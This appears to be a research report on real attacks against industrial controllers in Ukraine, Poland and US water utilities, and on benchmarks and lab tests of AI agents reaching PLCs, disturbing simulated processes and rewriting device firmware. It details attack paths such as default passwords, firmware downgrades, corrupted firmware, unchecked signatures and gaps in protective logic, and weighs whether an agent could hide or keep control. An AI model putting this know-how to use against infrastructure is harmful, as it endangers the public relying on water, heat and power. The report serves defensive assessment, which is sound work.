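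The second attack left more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, without heating for almost two days during freezing weather in January 2024. According to Dragos, an industrial security company, the attackers sent false values to the heating controllers. They also replaced the controllers' firmware with a genuine older version that could not send readings to the utility's monitoring system, so they didn't have to write any firmware themselves. A check of the maker's signature might not have caught the change, because an old version can carry a valid signature, so the owner would have needed a rule against downgrades.

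### Poland's wind and solar farms

On December 29, 2025, attackers damaged controllers at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. They also attacked a manufacturing company and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

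The attackers targeted the substations that connect the farms to the grid. Each substation has a remote terminal unit, a controller that reports to the grid operator and relays the operator's commands. Most of the affected farms used a Hitachi model. The attackers logged in with a default account and uploaded firmware that they had deliberately corrupted, which made the controllers restart endlessly. CERT Polska noticed that the corrupted file was based on a version that none of the farms used, so the attackers had probably obtained it elsewhere and prepared it in advance.

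A signature check might have stopped the corrupted firmware. Hitachi had added one in an earlier update, but owners had to switch it on, and none of the farms whose controllers supported it had done so. Even if they had, the attackers might have bypassed the check through a flaw that, according to CERT Polska, was fixed only in a later version.

At farms with controllers from another maker, Mikronika, the attackers logged in with default passwords and deleted the system files. In two cases they did the same to protection relays, which isolate electrical faults. The default account on those relays would have been disabled if the owners had followed the manufacturer's instructions. Some operator computers had administrator passwords that differed from the usual ones. The attackers failed to guess them and left those computers undamaged.

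The attackers had first entered through firewalls that allowed remote access from the internet without a second login factor. Companies in the industry often use the same account and password at several sites, so one stolen password may have given access to many of them. The attackers had at least partly automated the destruction, which went through each site's devices in order of network address. If it failed on one device, it did not continue to the rest of the devices in that part of the network.

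The grid operator lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to interrupt production, but even losing all 30 farms at once would not have made the Polish grid unstable. At the large heat and power plant, security software on the computers blocked the wiping malware, and customers did not lose heating.

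CERT Polska attributes the attacks to a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, mainly because of the servers and routers the attackers used. Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* links that group to Russia's FSB but notes that other companies suspect Sandworm, the military intelligence unit behind VPNFilter.

### The Polish plant that the attackers entered through a PLC

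Attackers hit a smaller heat and power plant the same morning, and investigators took more than three months to work out how. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attack stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system at the plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The attackers switched Siemens PLCs into stop mode and set a password that kept staff from restarting them or changing their logic. The outage did not involve the PLCs' firmware.

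The staff reset the PLCs to factory settings and loaded the control logic from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The recovery also erased the PLCs' logs, which Siemens confirmed nobody could restore. Nothing suggests that the attackers altered these PLCs' firmware, but a recovery like this could leave an implant in place and remove evidence of how it got there.

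The attackers got in through another PLC, a WAGO model that had a built-in mobile modem and still used its default password. It connected the plant to the grid operator over a private mobile network, which the attackers had reached from a wind farm they had already entered. The network was set to let any device on it contact any other, which CERT Polska found to be common in Poland. From December 18 until the attack on December 29, the attackers used the PLC as a relay into the plant's control network.

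This may be the most relevant incident to the question of hidden footholds. The attackers had access through a PLC for eleven days, and they seem to have needed only a password and the PLC's existing remote login service. They then damaged its storage so badly that the PLC would not start. A factory reset did not repair it, and investigators could not recover any data, even in a laboratory. The attackers probably did this to remove the evidence, since it also ended their access through that PLC.

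Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant on the day of the attack, and the company assumed that one of their engineers had caused the outage by mistake. It told CERT Polska about the outage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. If this plant had been the only target, the outage might have been attributed to a contractor's error.

### American water utilities in 2026

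In April 2026, six US agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated attackers were exploiting PLCs open to the internet. Crowell & Moring's *Federal Agencies Warn of Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploiting Internet-Facing Operational Technology Devices* (2026) reports that several organizations had already suffered disruption and financial losses. According to a summary of the warning by the security company Field Effect, the attackers used the PLC makers' own engineering software. They copied project files, changed control logic and altered what the operators' displays showed. On July 22 the agencies updated the warning, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), with advice on finding malicious changes in reusable blocks of PLC code.

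A few days later, attackers disrupted water systems in more than 30 Minnesota communities. The affected controllers were two older Rockwell models, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. Avertium's *Coordinated Attack on Rockwell MicroLogix PLCs Disrupts Water Systems Across 7 States* reports that the attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords. A controller with the wrong address loses contact with the rest of the system, and the new password makes it hard for the owner to restore the correct one. Changing these settings requires no knowledge of how a water system works.

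McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports that an operator in the town of Braham arrived on a Monday morning to find the treatment plant's pump not working. Staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Residents noticed nothing because the water tower normally holds enough for two days. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* reports an outage of nearly two hours and dates it to July 13, two weeks before the date in most other reports.

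Plymouth found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. It disconnected the PLCs from the mobile network and ran the sites by hand until it had dealt with the intrusion. Michigan reported attacks on nine of its water systems but said all were operating safely.

Some utilities fared worse. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) mentions flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* reports that some utilities outside Minnesota told residents to boil their water. The FBI says the severity depended on the PLC model, whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation.

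The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) knew of incidents in at least seven states by July 30. In August, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) put the total at dozens of utilities in at least 12 states. Officials told reporters that they suspected Iran, but the federal government had not confirmed this by August 4 (University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems*, 2026).

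### Why exposed controllers are easy to find

The July attacks came more than three months after the April warning and more than two and a half years after the Unitronics attacks showed the same weakness. Attackers can look up exposed controllers on public scanning services, which list devices that respond over the internet.

Such a listing shows only that an attacker can reach a controller. The controller may still reject unauthorized changes, or it may only monitor equipment. The listings also omit controllers behind a poorly protected firewall or on a private mobile network, as in Poland.

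Owners may not know their controllers are exposed. Installers and maintenance companies often add a remote connection for their own convenience, and a small utility may have nobody who checks. In their August advisory on Siemens PLCs, US agencies said that customers of such companies may be unaware of the exposure and urged them to check their systems themselves.

### AI-written scripts and the FBI warning

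On August 19, 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (advisory AA26-231A) that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens PLCs in the United States. The attackers look for PLCs that are open to the internet and run outdated software or have weak passwords. They combine AI-written code with freely available software for talking to these PLCs, and disguise the result as an ordinary monitoring tool. Their targets include some safety controllers.

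The agencies report no physical disruption from this campaign and describe it as preparation. The attackers read data from PLCs and wrote some data to them. The agencies suggest that possible reasons for writing data include testing what the scripts could do and preparing for a later attack. They call the activity "persistent reconnaissance", where "persistent" refers to the attackers' continuing interest in their targets, not to implants left on the PLCs. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* also interprets the advisory as describing mainly reconnaissance and testing. The agencies did not say who was responsible.

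The agencies judge that AI dramatically reduces the skill and time people need for these attacks. Proctor, who runs a company that tests the security of industrial systems, told Greig, "The barrier that used to be expertise is now time". Someone who has never programmed a PLC can get a working script from AI and improve it after each failure. The agencies describe people using AI to write tools, not an agent that chooses a plant and attacks it without being told to.

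Czarny, who heads the security company OPSWAT, instead argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) that owners should stop giving attackers a path to critical systems, whether a person or an AI writes the scripts. Both men sell security services, but the July attacks support Czarny's view because changing an address and a password on an exposed controller was easy before AI could write code. AI help probably matters more for attacks that require knowledge of the industrial process, but public evidence on this is still limited.

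On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned about attacks that AI tools carry out largely automatically. Attackers have used such tools since at least October against organizations in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, according to the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the term a presidential order requires federal agencies to use for AI, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.) The tools handle the stages of an intrusion from reconnaissance to data theft. One of them is ARTEX, an open-source program for automated security testing.

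Although that warning refers to critical infrastructure, the activity the FBI describes in technical detail targets login systems, web applications and cloud accounts. Energy companies use all of these in their offices, and an intruder can steal data from them without reaching the control systems. The warning is still relevant to plants because attackers have entered control systems through office networks, in Ukraine and Saudi Arabia for example, but it is not evidence that AI tools have caused physical damage.

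ThreatRoundup (2026) reports that people pick the targets and supervise the tools in these attacks too. It also cites a count by The Hacker News of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the code-sharing site GitHub removed ARTEX in October. Some belong to legitimate testers, but removing the original did not stop people from using copies. Skinner reports that CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal, state and local bodies and infrastructure organizations.

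### How much firmware mattered

| Incident | What the attackers changed | Physical result | How they got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, 2009–2010 | Control logic | Loss of about 1,000 centrifuges (an estimate) | Infected engineering computers |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Breaker commands; overwrote gateway firmware | 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | Stolen remote-access passwords |
| Saudi plant, 2017 | Control logic and running firmware of safety controllers | Emergency shutdowns; several days of lost production | Office network, then the safety network |
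| Viasat, 2022 | Overwrote modems' permanent memory | No loss of generation; 5,800 turbines without remote control | Misconfigured remote-access gateway |
| Unitronics, 2023 | Control logic and displays | About 180 Irish homes without water for two days | Controllers open to the internet |
| Lviv, 2024 | Live values; installed older firmware | More than 600 buildings without heating for almost two days | Probably a vulnerable router |
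| Poland, 2025 | Corrupted firmware, deleted files, stopped and locked PLCs | Short turbine outage; no customer lost supply | Firewalls without a second login factor |
| US water, July 2026 | Addresses and passwords | Stopped pumps, low pressure, some flooding | Controllers open to the internet |

Attackers destroyed the firmware of industrial devices in two of these eight incidents, Ukraine in 2015 and Poland, and the attack on Viasat's modems was very similar. At Natanz, in the Unitronics attacks and in the American water systems, attackers did damage by changing logic or settings. The attackers in Saudi Arabia and Lviv left devices running on changed firmware, but this gave them hidden control only in Saudi Arabia, and only in working memory. So none of the eight is a confirmed case of a lasting firmware implant in an industrial controller.

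Destroying firmware is much easier than secretly controlling it. An attacker who wants to stop a device only has to damage the firmware file, without understanding most of it. An implant has to do everything the original firmware did, on time, plus whatever the attacker wants. Destruction also slows the owner's recovery and can erase evidence. But the attacker can no longer use the device, and the owner notices almost at once. Bricking controllers can therefore do real harm, but it is a poor way for an AI agent or anyone else to keep control of equipment. Threatening to destroy firmware might be more useful to an attacker than doing it, though the threat would give up secrecy.

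Direct exposure to the internet was enough in two of the eight incidents, but those two account for most of the water utilities that attackers reached. In Poland, too, attackers mainly needed remote access protected by a single password and devices that still had default passwords. Only Natanz required attackers to cross a gap between the internet and the plant. At most sites like these, an AI agent with modest skills could cause an outage without changing any firmware.

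Attackers physically destroyed machinery in only one of the eight incidents, at Natanz. At least two other attacks may also have done so. Germany's information security office reported in 2014 that a cyberattack had caused massive damage at an unnamed steelworks, but it published few details. In 2022, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow released a video of a fire at an Iranian steel plant and claimed to have caused it. Damaging a machine is usually harder than stopping it, which may take only one command, because the attacker has to understand the machine and get past its safety systems.

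The harm stayed small mostly because of measures outside computer security. Crews closed breakers by hand in Ukraine, stored water supplied Braham, and wind turbines ran without their modems. Backups of the control logic shortened the outages in Braham and at the Polish heat plant. These protections work equally well against a human attacker and an AI agent, but they give operators only limited time. Braham's tower would have run dry in about two days, and a utility with 16 compromised sites needs enough staff to run all of them by hand.

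As with firmware implants, the public record omits intruders who stayed hidden, and it may also omit some visible effects. Staff at the Saudi plant took the first shutdown for an equipment fault, and the Polish heat plant blamed a contractor. In both cases, other attacks on the same day or soon afterwards led investigators to the real cause. If one plant had a single unexplained stoppage, staff would probably make repairs without an investigation.

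## Can AI agents make an industrial controller disturb a physical process?

AI agents can do this in laboratories. In PLCBench, which Zhou and colleagues published in August 2026, agents used real PLCs to push simulated processes into a harmful state and hold them there in 75 of 240 runs. The best of the five models succeeded in about four runs out of five. But the researchers had told the agents to do harm and had already put them on the PLC's network, where nobody was trying to stop them. In other tests from 2026, agents have also become good at the earlier step of getting from an office network to the controllers.

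### How PLCBench works

PLCBench connects a real PLC to a simulated plant, a setup engineers call hardware-in-the-loop testing. A computer models the tanks and heaters, sends sensor readings to the PLC, receives its commands and calculates how the plant would respond. The test includes the quirks of commercial controllers, and no equipment is damaged if an agent disturbs the process.

The four PLCs came from Siemens, Schneider Electric, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi. Each used a different protocol, the set of rules machines use to exchange messages. The simulated processes were a single tank, a heating process, a vessel where level and temperature both matter, and a group of four connected tanks. Each of the five models attempted all 16 combinations of PLC and process three times, for a total of 240 runs.

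An agent started with the PLC's network address, a description of the process and the harmful state it had to cause. It could watch some readings from the process and had a command line and public software for communicating with PLCs. It had an hour and 100 actions to find out which protocol the PLC used, which stored values controlled what, and how the control logic worked.

A run counted as a success only if the harmful state lasted 30 seconds without a break. For the single tank, the harmful state was a level above 85%. The simulator recorded the process ten times a second, and one reading outside the harmful range restarted the 30-second count.

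Before testing any agents, Zhou and colleagues ran each combination for an hour without interference to make sure that the process did not go wrong on its own. They also confirmed that a script with full knowledge of the setup could reach the harmful state, so an agent's failure could not be due to a broken test rig or an impossible goal. They counted a run as a failure if the model refused the task.

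### Where the runs failed

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 240 | |
| Found the PLC's service | 191 | 49 |
| Read data from the PLC | 142 | 49 |
| Wrote a value that the PLC accepted | 141 | 1 |
| Wrote a value that the process depended on | 137 | 4 |
| Disturbed the process for 5 seconds | 115 | 22 |
| Held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

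Most failures came at the beginning or the end of the attack. Agents failed to get any data out of the PLC in 98 runs, and in another 62 they changed a value that the process depended on but could not sustain the harm. In 96% of the runs where an agent could read from the PLC, it went on to write such a value.

The 96% figure comes from PLCs that Zhou and colleagues had deliberately left writable, so anyone who could read from one could also write to it. Many real PLCs are just as open, as the attacks on water utilities showed, but the figure can't be used to predict how an agent would do against a PLC with a password or a locked key switch.

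### One model did much better than the rest

| Model | Successful runs (of 48) | Combinations with at least one success (of 16) | Combinations with three successes (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

GPT 5.5 succeeded in 79% of its runs. The other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192 runs (19%). The overall rate of 31% therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. The ranking of those four is uncertain because their margins of error overlap.

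GPT 5.5 was better than the other models both at getting into the PLC and at using it. It wrote a value that mattered in 40 of its 48 runs (83%), compared with 97 of 192 (51%) for the others. It then caused lasting harm in 38 of those 40 runs (95%), while the others did so in 37 of 97 (38%). The difference was bigger in controlling the process, which we might have expected to be the harder part for a language model.

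GPT 5.5 succeeded in all three attempts in only nine of the 16 combinations, but it succeeded at least once in every combination, which is enough for an attacker who can retry. Attackers can also choose the best available model, so GPT 5.5's 79% success rate matters more to defenders than the average across models.

### Unfamiliar interfaces

Agents' early progress depended almost entirely on which PLC they targeted. They read data from the Siemens PLC in all 60 runs and from the Schneider Electric PLC in 58. They found the Beckhoff PLC's service in every run but read data in only 12. They found the Mitsubishi PLC's service in only 12 runs, but read data in all of those.

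Only GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash read data from the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi PLCs. The other three models failed to do so in all 72 of their runs on these PLCs. Refusals probably explain few of the failures on the Beckhoff PLC, because 40 of the 48 runs that stopped there used all 100 actions.

Each protocol appeared on only one PLC, so the cause could be the protocol, something else about the device, or the public software for it. A separate test provides a little more evidence, using a software PLC with one widely supported protocol for all four processes. Agents wrote a value that mattered in all 60 runs and then held the harmful state in 30 of them. That 50% is close to the 55% on the physical PLCs after the same kind of write, so an easier interface helped agents make the write more often but did not help them hold the harmful state afterwards.

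Zhou and colleagues describe unfamiliar interfaces as friction and warn owners not to treat them as a lasting barrier. The warning seems right, because GPT 5.5 read data in 16 of its 24 runs on the two difficult PLCs, with no manual for either deployment and only an hour to work. Better public software or a larger budget, neither of which the owner controls, could remove much of the remaining difficulty.

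### The controller's own corrections

In 62 runs, an agent wrote a value that the process depended on but did not achieve its goal. The PLC was still running its normal cycle, and its control logic kept adjusting the process toward its intended state. If the agent moved the process anyway, protective rules in the same program could move it back.

The goals made this harder because the harmful range was often narrow. In the heating process, the harmful state began above 130°C, but the program forced cooling above 135°C. An agent had to get the temperature into that 5°C range without triggering the cooling.

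Success varied with the process. In runs where agents wrote a value that mattered, they held the harmful state in 25 of 34 for the single tank, 20 of 36 for the heating process, 19 of 34 for the vessel and 11 of 33 for the four tanks. The four-tank goal was the most demanding because one tank had to be nearly full while another stayed about half full, and water flowing through the system affected both. In the heating process and the vessel combined, agents caused a disturbance in 65 of 70 such runs but sustained the harm in only 39. Across the test, DeepSeek V4 Pro likewise caused a short disturbance in 20 of the 23 runs where it wrote a value that mattered, but held the harmful state in only five.

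The protective rules acted only on extreme values of single measurements, so they missed harmful states that were just short of those limits or that involved combinations no rule covered. For example, the tank's program intervened at 90%, so the level could stay at 86% indefinitely. Zhou and colleagues recommend, but did not test, independent safety mechanisms that do not rely on values an intruder can change through the same interface, for plants with serious hazards.

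This barrier protects only against an attacker who wants to steer a process. The people who attacked American water systems in July 2026 only changed addresses and passwords, which the PLC's corrections cannot counter. PLCBench did not allow such changes, so an agent that could make them might cause an outage much more often than these figures suggest.

### What happened when agents could see more

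The researchers repeated 90 of the runs with extra information about the process, including intermediate physical values and the state of the control loop. These runs used the Siemens and Schneider Electric PLCs, which agents could already read, and excluded the single tank. The number of successful runs rose from 38 to 57. Among runs with a write that mattered, the success rate rose from 44% to 64%.

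A real plant has far more of this information than PLCBench offered. Operators' screens show the whole process at once, and an engineering station often holds the control logic with comments explaining it. The intruders who caused the Ukrainian blackout worked through the operators' software. An agent with the same access would probably do better than one that saw only a few readings, so PLCBench may well underestimate it.

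Operators need the data to run the plant safely, so owners can't simply hide it. Zhou and colleagues suggest separating the right to see detailed data from the right to change values. A contractor who monitors a pump remotely, for instance, rarely needs permission to start it.

### What PLCBench leaves out

The researchers gave the agents network access to the PLC, so the agents did not have to break in. There were no operators to notice the rising level or switch the pump to manual. The simulation also did not model damage. Keeping a tank above 85% for half a minute may do no harm, and the attack on Natanz took months to wear out centrifuges.

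PLCBench gives no evidence about firmware persistence because its rules limited agents to live values. The rules also barred agents from leaving a program running to keep interfering, and the researchers restored the PLC after each run.

Some of the rules made the agents less disruptive than a real intruder might be. The agents were told to change one value or a small group at a time, and the researchers capped traffic to the PLC at ten successful operations per second. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, points out that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may disrupt them. In a real plant, some of the 98 runs that never read any data might have caused disruption anyway. They might also have attracted attention, since a computer that spends an hour failing to connect to a PLC is conspicuous to anyone monitoring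 the network.

### Getting from the office network to the plant

Most attackers have to get through other systems before they can reach a PLC. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studies these earlier steps with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to attack. One range, Cooling Tower, focuses on OT.

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete the Cooling Tower range. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the result is weak evidence about how skilled it is with industrial systems. In May, a newer version became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. On the institute's other range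 at the time, a corporate network attack called The Last Ones, the newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version.

About a month after one range was reported as unsolved, a newer version of an existing model solved it. But both ranges were easy targets in some ways. They represented small, undefended networks, and the model started with access to them and faced no penalty for setting off security alerts.

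The institute has since built harder ranges. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described results on one of them, a corporate network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved the range in all 12 runs, a result also reported in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an infrastructure problem stopped the last one. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run.

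Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The paper's main caveats are that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Despite its name, Zero Energy tests attacks on a corporate network, so it doesn't show that these models can control a pump. It is still relevant because owners often rely on the office network to keep outsiders away from their PLCs. It also suggests that PLCBench is already out of date as a measure of the best models. GPT 5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, while the newer models have solved a much harder range every time. We don't know how much of that improvement would carry over to controlling a physical process.

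### Booz Allen's laboratory test

In October 2026, the US contractor Booz Allen reported a test that covered more of the attack path. The company gave AI models targets in an isolated OT laboratory with physical equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when something blocked them, and moved equipment within minutes.

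Accounts differ on what the headline figure of 16 minutes measures. Townsend reports that the models took just over 16 minutes to get from a compromised system at the edge of the network to the industrial control network. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, reports that the 16 minutes also included moving physical equipment. Either way, a plant that relies on staff to notice an intruder and disconnect the controllers would have very little time.

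The test is valuable because real equipment moved, which did not happen in PLCBench, but it is harder to learn from. Meeting every objective could mean succeeding on the first attempt or the tenth, so we can't compare this result with PLCBench's success rates. A perfect score also doesn't show which protections slow an agent down. The models started with the perimeter already compromised, so the 16 minutes don't include the break-in.

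Booz Allen also has a commercial interest. In a September announcement, Booz Allen (2026) promoted its report on AI as an attacker and described itself as a builder of products for defense and national security. That interest is a reason to put more weight on PLCBench, whose whole method is public, but not to dismiss Booz Allen's result, which fits with the others.

Booz Allen also publishes the Cyber Weapon Index, a regular ranking of models that covers ordinary computer networks and the search for software flaws. In the October edition, GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model that people can run on their own computers, scored 70 for carrying out attacks, against 86 for the best American model (Booz Allen, 2026). The previous highest Chinese score was 47. Models that people can download may be further behind on industrial tasks, since the two Chinese models in PLCBench succeeded in only 14 of 96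 runs.

### Planning and analysis

Some widely reported results measure knowledge of industrial systems more than the ability to control equipment. Sabin describes a study by Frenos, an industrial security company, that asked ten unnamed models to plan attacks on industrial systems. Three of them produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts, while three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in between 18% and 32%. The strongest foreign model with downloadable weights succeeded in 36%.

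No model carried out its plan, and the PLCBench results suggest that this matters. In that benchmark, 45% of the runs that had already written a relevant value still failed to hold the harmful state. A plan can look complete and still fail because the control logic reacts in a way the planner did not foresee. However, Frenos used a simple setup that gave the models little help, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thought a better one would have improved their results.

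AI has also done well in an industrial security contest run by Dragos, in which teams solve puzzles based on industrial systems. In *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues describe how their company's agent, CAI, competed against more than 1,000 teams in October 2025. CAI solved 32 of the 34 challenges and briefly led after seven hours. It finished sixth, although its operators had stopped it halfway through the 48-hour contest. The top three teams solved 33.

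The puzzles mostly required contestants to examine logs, recorded network traffic and suspicious files, as a defender would after an attack. None of this work involved making a live PLC disturb a process. CAI also had some help from people, who fetched the challenges, submitted the answers and gave it minimal hints, and it used every official hint available. The contest is good evidence that unfamiliar industrial data is no longer much of an obstacle to AI, which fits with how quickly GPT 5.5 learned to use PLCs that nobody had explained to it.

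PNNL, a US national laboratory, has already used an AI system to work through an attack of more than 100 steps on a simulated water treatment plant to improve the plant's defenses (PNNL, 2026). This took three hours instead of the usual weeks. The AI system was Claude, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*.

### Reaching and writing to controllers

The tests are strong evidence that AI agents have the skill to reach an unprotected PLC and write to it. In PLCBench, agents wrote to PLCs from four manufacturers, and in Cooling Tower and Booz Allen's laboratory, they crossed into industrial systems from elsewhere. The evidence that agents can carry out a complete attack is weaker. Zero Energy was a corporate network with strong security, while PLCBench used real controllers with no security, so multiplying their success rates would not give a reliable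 estimate of the chance of a complete attack.

None of these tests measured whether an agent could stay hidden. The agents had no reason to avoid detection, and most worked in environments that nobody was monitoring. An agent trying to stay hidden would need to make fewer attempts, but successful runs in PLCBench typically took dozens of actions. People had also told the agents to attack, so the tests measured their ability to do so rather than their inclination.

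### How much a test range resembles a real plant

These ranges had no defenders, which is fairly realistic for many plants. Dragos estimates that fewer than one in ten OT networks have monitoring that could detect intruders mapping out how to disrupt a process, CSO Online (2026) reported in March. Dragos sells such monitoring, so it may overstate the problem, but the water utilities that left PLCs open to the internet were probably not watching them closely. Experts interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) still named exposed equipment, weak passwords and poorly separated networks as central concerns.

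Alspach also mentions a real intrusion in January 2026, when someone who had broken into the office network of a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico used Claude to explore it. The model identified an industrial gateway. A person was directing the intrusion, but the ranges simulate the same step from office computers toward industrial equipment.

The ranges simulate the physical side of a plant much less realistically. PLCBench did not include alarms, overflow pipes, separate safety controllers or staff who could open a valve by hand. Its results therefore better indicate how often an agent could disturb a process at a neglected site than how often anyone would get hurt.

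The PLCBench test resembles a small pumping station more closely than a refinery. Each run involved a single controller, while a large plant has many, and the agent would first have to work out which one mattered. A small pumping station may have only one or two controllers, and it is also the kind of site least likely to have a security team.

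## Can AI agents rewrite a device's firmware?

AI agents have rewritten the firmware of a webcam, a desk light and an old PC for their owners. An agent got new code to run on a PLC only with a lot of expert help, then destroyed the device while trying to build an implant. No agent in these cases defeated a check that runs at start-up.

Changing firmware is different from changing live values, which was all that PLCBench allowed. The agent has to understand machine code for an unfamiliar device, usually without the source code. It then has to produce a modified version that still works and get the device to store it, not just run some code in working memory.

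### Forescout's PLC experiment

Around the start of September 2026, the security company Forescout described an attempt to attack a PLC with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The attempt used a known flaw in a file-transfer service found in several makers' products. The flaw lets someone run code on the device without a password. Forescout had already written a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) for one WAGO PLC and wanted Claude to adapt it to a similar WAGO model. This was not simple, because the exploit relied on the exact layout of the first PLC's memory.

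Claude had the old exploit, the second PLC's firmware file, software for analyzing machine code, and the PLC to test on. It had no source code and no debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing inside a device. Forescout began with Sonnet 4.6. When a researcher asked the model to find the flaw, it found a different, possibly new one, which Forescout set aside. In a later session, the model misread the firmware and produced an exploit that didn't work. With more guidance, it crashed the PLC, which confirmed that the known flaw was there.

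Controlling the PLC took much longer than crashing it. Claude spent hours on wrong theories and unrelated code, and several sessions reached the limit of how much text the model could handle. The researchers switched to Opus 4.6, which could handle five times as much text, told it to ask for help when it was unsure, and showed it where the flaw was. Claude and a researcher then worked out that the PLC was erasing the new code before it could run. After they solved that problem, Claude produced two working test programs in 12 minutes, each of which made the PLC send a harmless network message.

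This final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage. These figures exclude the earlier sessions and the researchers' time. Forescout accepts that, for now, the same researcher could have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI.

Forescout then asked Claude to turn the test programs into an implant that would accept commands over the network. Claude tried increasingly complex programs while exploring the PLC's memory. One of them wrote to an area connected to the permanent flash memory, which permanently disabled the PLC.

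The exploit in Forescout's experiment ran code on the PLC, but Forescout does not report that any of that code survived a restart. The only lasting change was accidental, so the experiment is not an example of an agent successfully rewriting firmware.

### Schlarp's five devices

Schlarp reports in *Everything I own, owned* that he had an easier time with the devices around his desk. TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus* identifies him as a senior security engineer at Amazon. For each device, he downloaded the manufacturer's firmware and update program and gave them to Claude Opus 5, with the device connected. He asked the model to document the firmware, write its own update program and find out how the device protected itself. His standard instructions limited Claude to interactions that would not change the device. He asked for changes later, when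 the results looked promising.

Work on the five devices took about 13 hours of machine time and 98 prompts, over two weeks of evenings. Some of the prompts only told Claude to keep going.

| Device | Machine work | Prompts | Signed updates? | Check at start-up? | Modified firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insta360 Link webcam | 3.7 hours | 33 | No, only a checksum | None that stopped the change | Installed |
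| ASUS PG42UQ monitor | 1.2 hours | 13 | No, only a checksum | None found | Judged possible, not tried |
| Shure MV7 microphone | 4.2 hours | 32 | No | Not reported | Judged possible, no installation reported |
| Elgato Cam Link 4K video adapter | 1.5 hours | 10 | No | Not reported | Judged possible, no installation reported |
| Elgato Key Light Mini | 2.4 hours | 10 | Yes | No | Installed |

A checksum catches accidental damage to a file, but anyone who changes the file can calculate a new one. Only the key light verified the maker's signature, and it did so only during updates. Claude found another flaw that let it turn off that check while the key light was running. Schlarp then installed firmware that changed only the device's name. The change to the webcam was more worrying because it kept the camera's green light off during recording. The camera still tilts downward when it is not in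 use, so a careful owner might notice something wrong.

The other three results are weaker evidence. A device that seems to accept any firmware may still reject a changed version at start-up, or stop working because of a mistake in it. Schlarp found the part of the monitor's firmware he wanted to change, but did not dare install a new version on such an expensive device.

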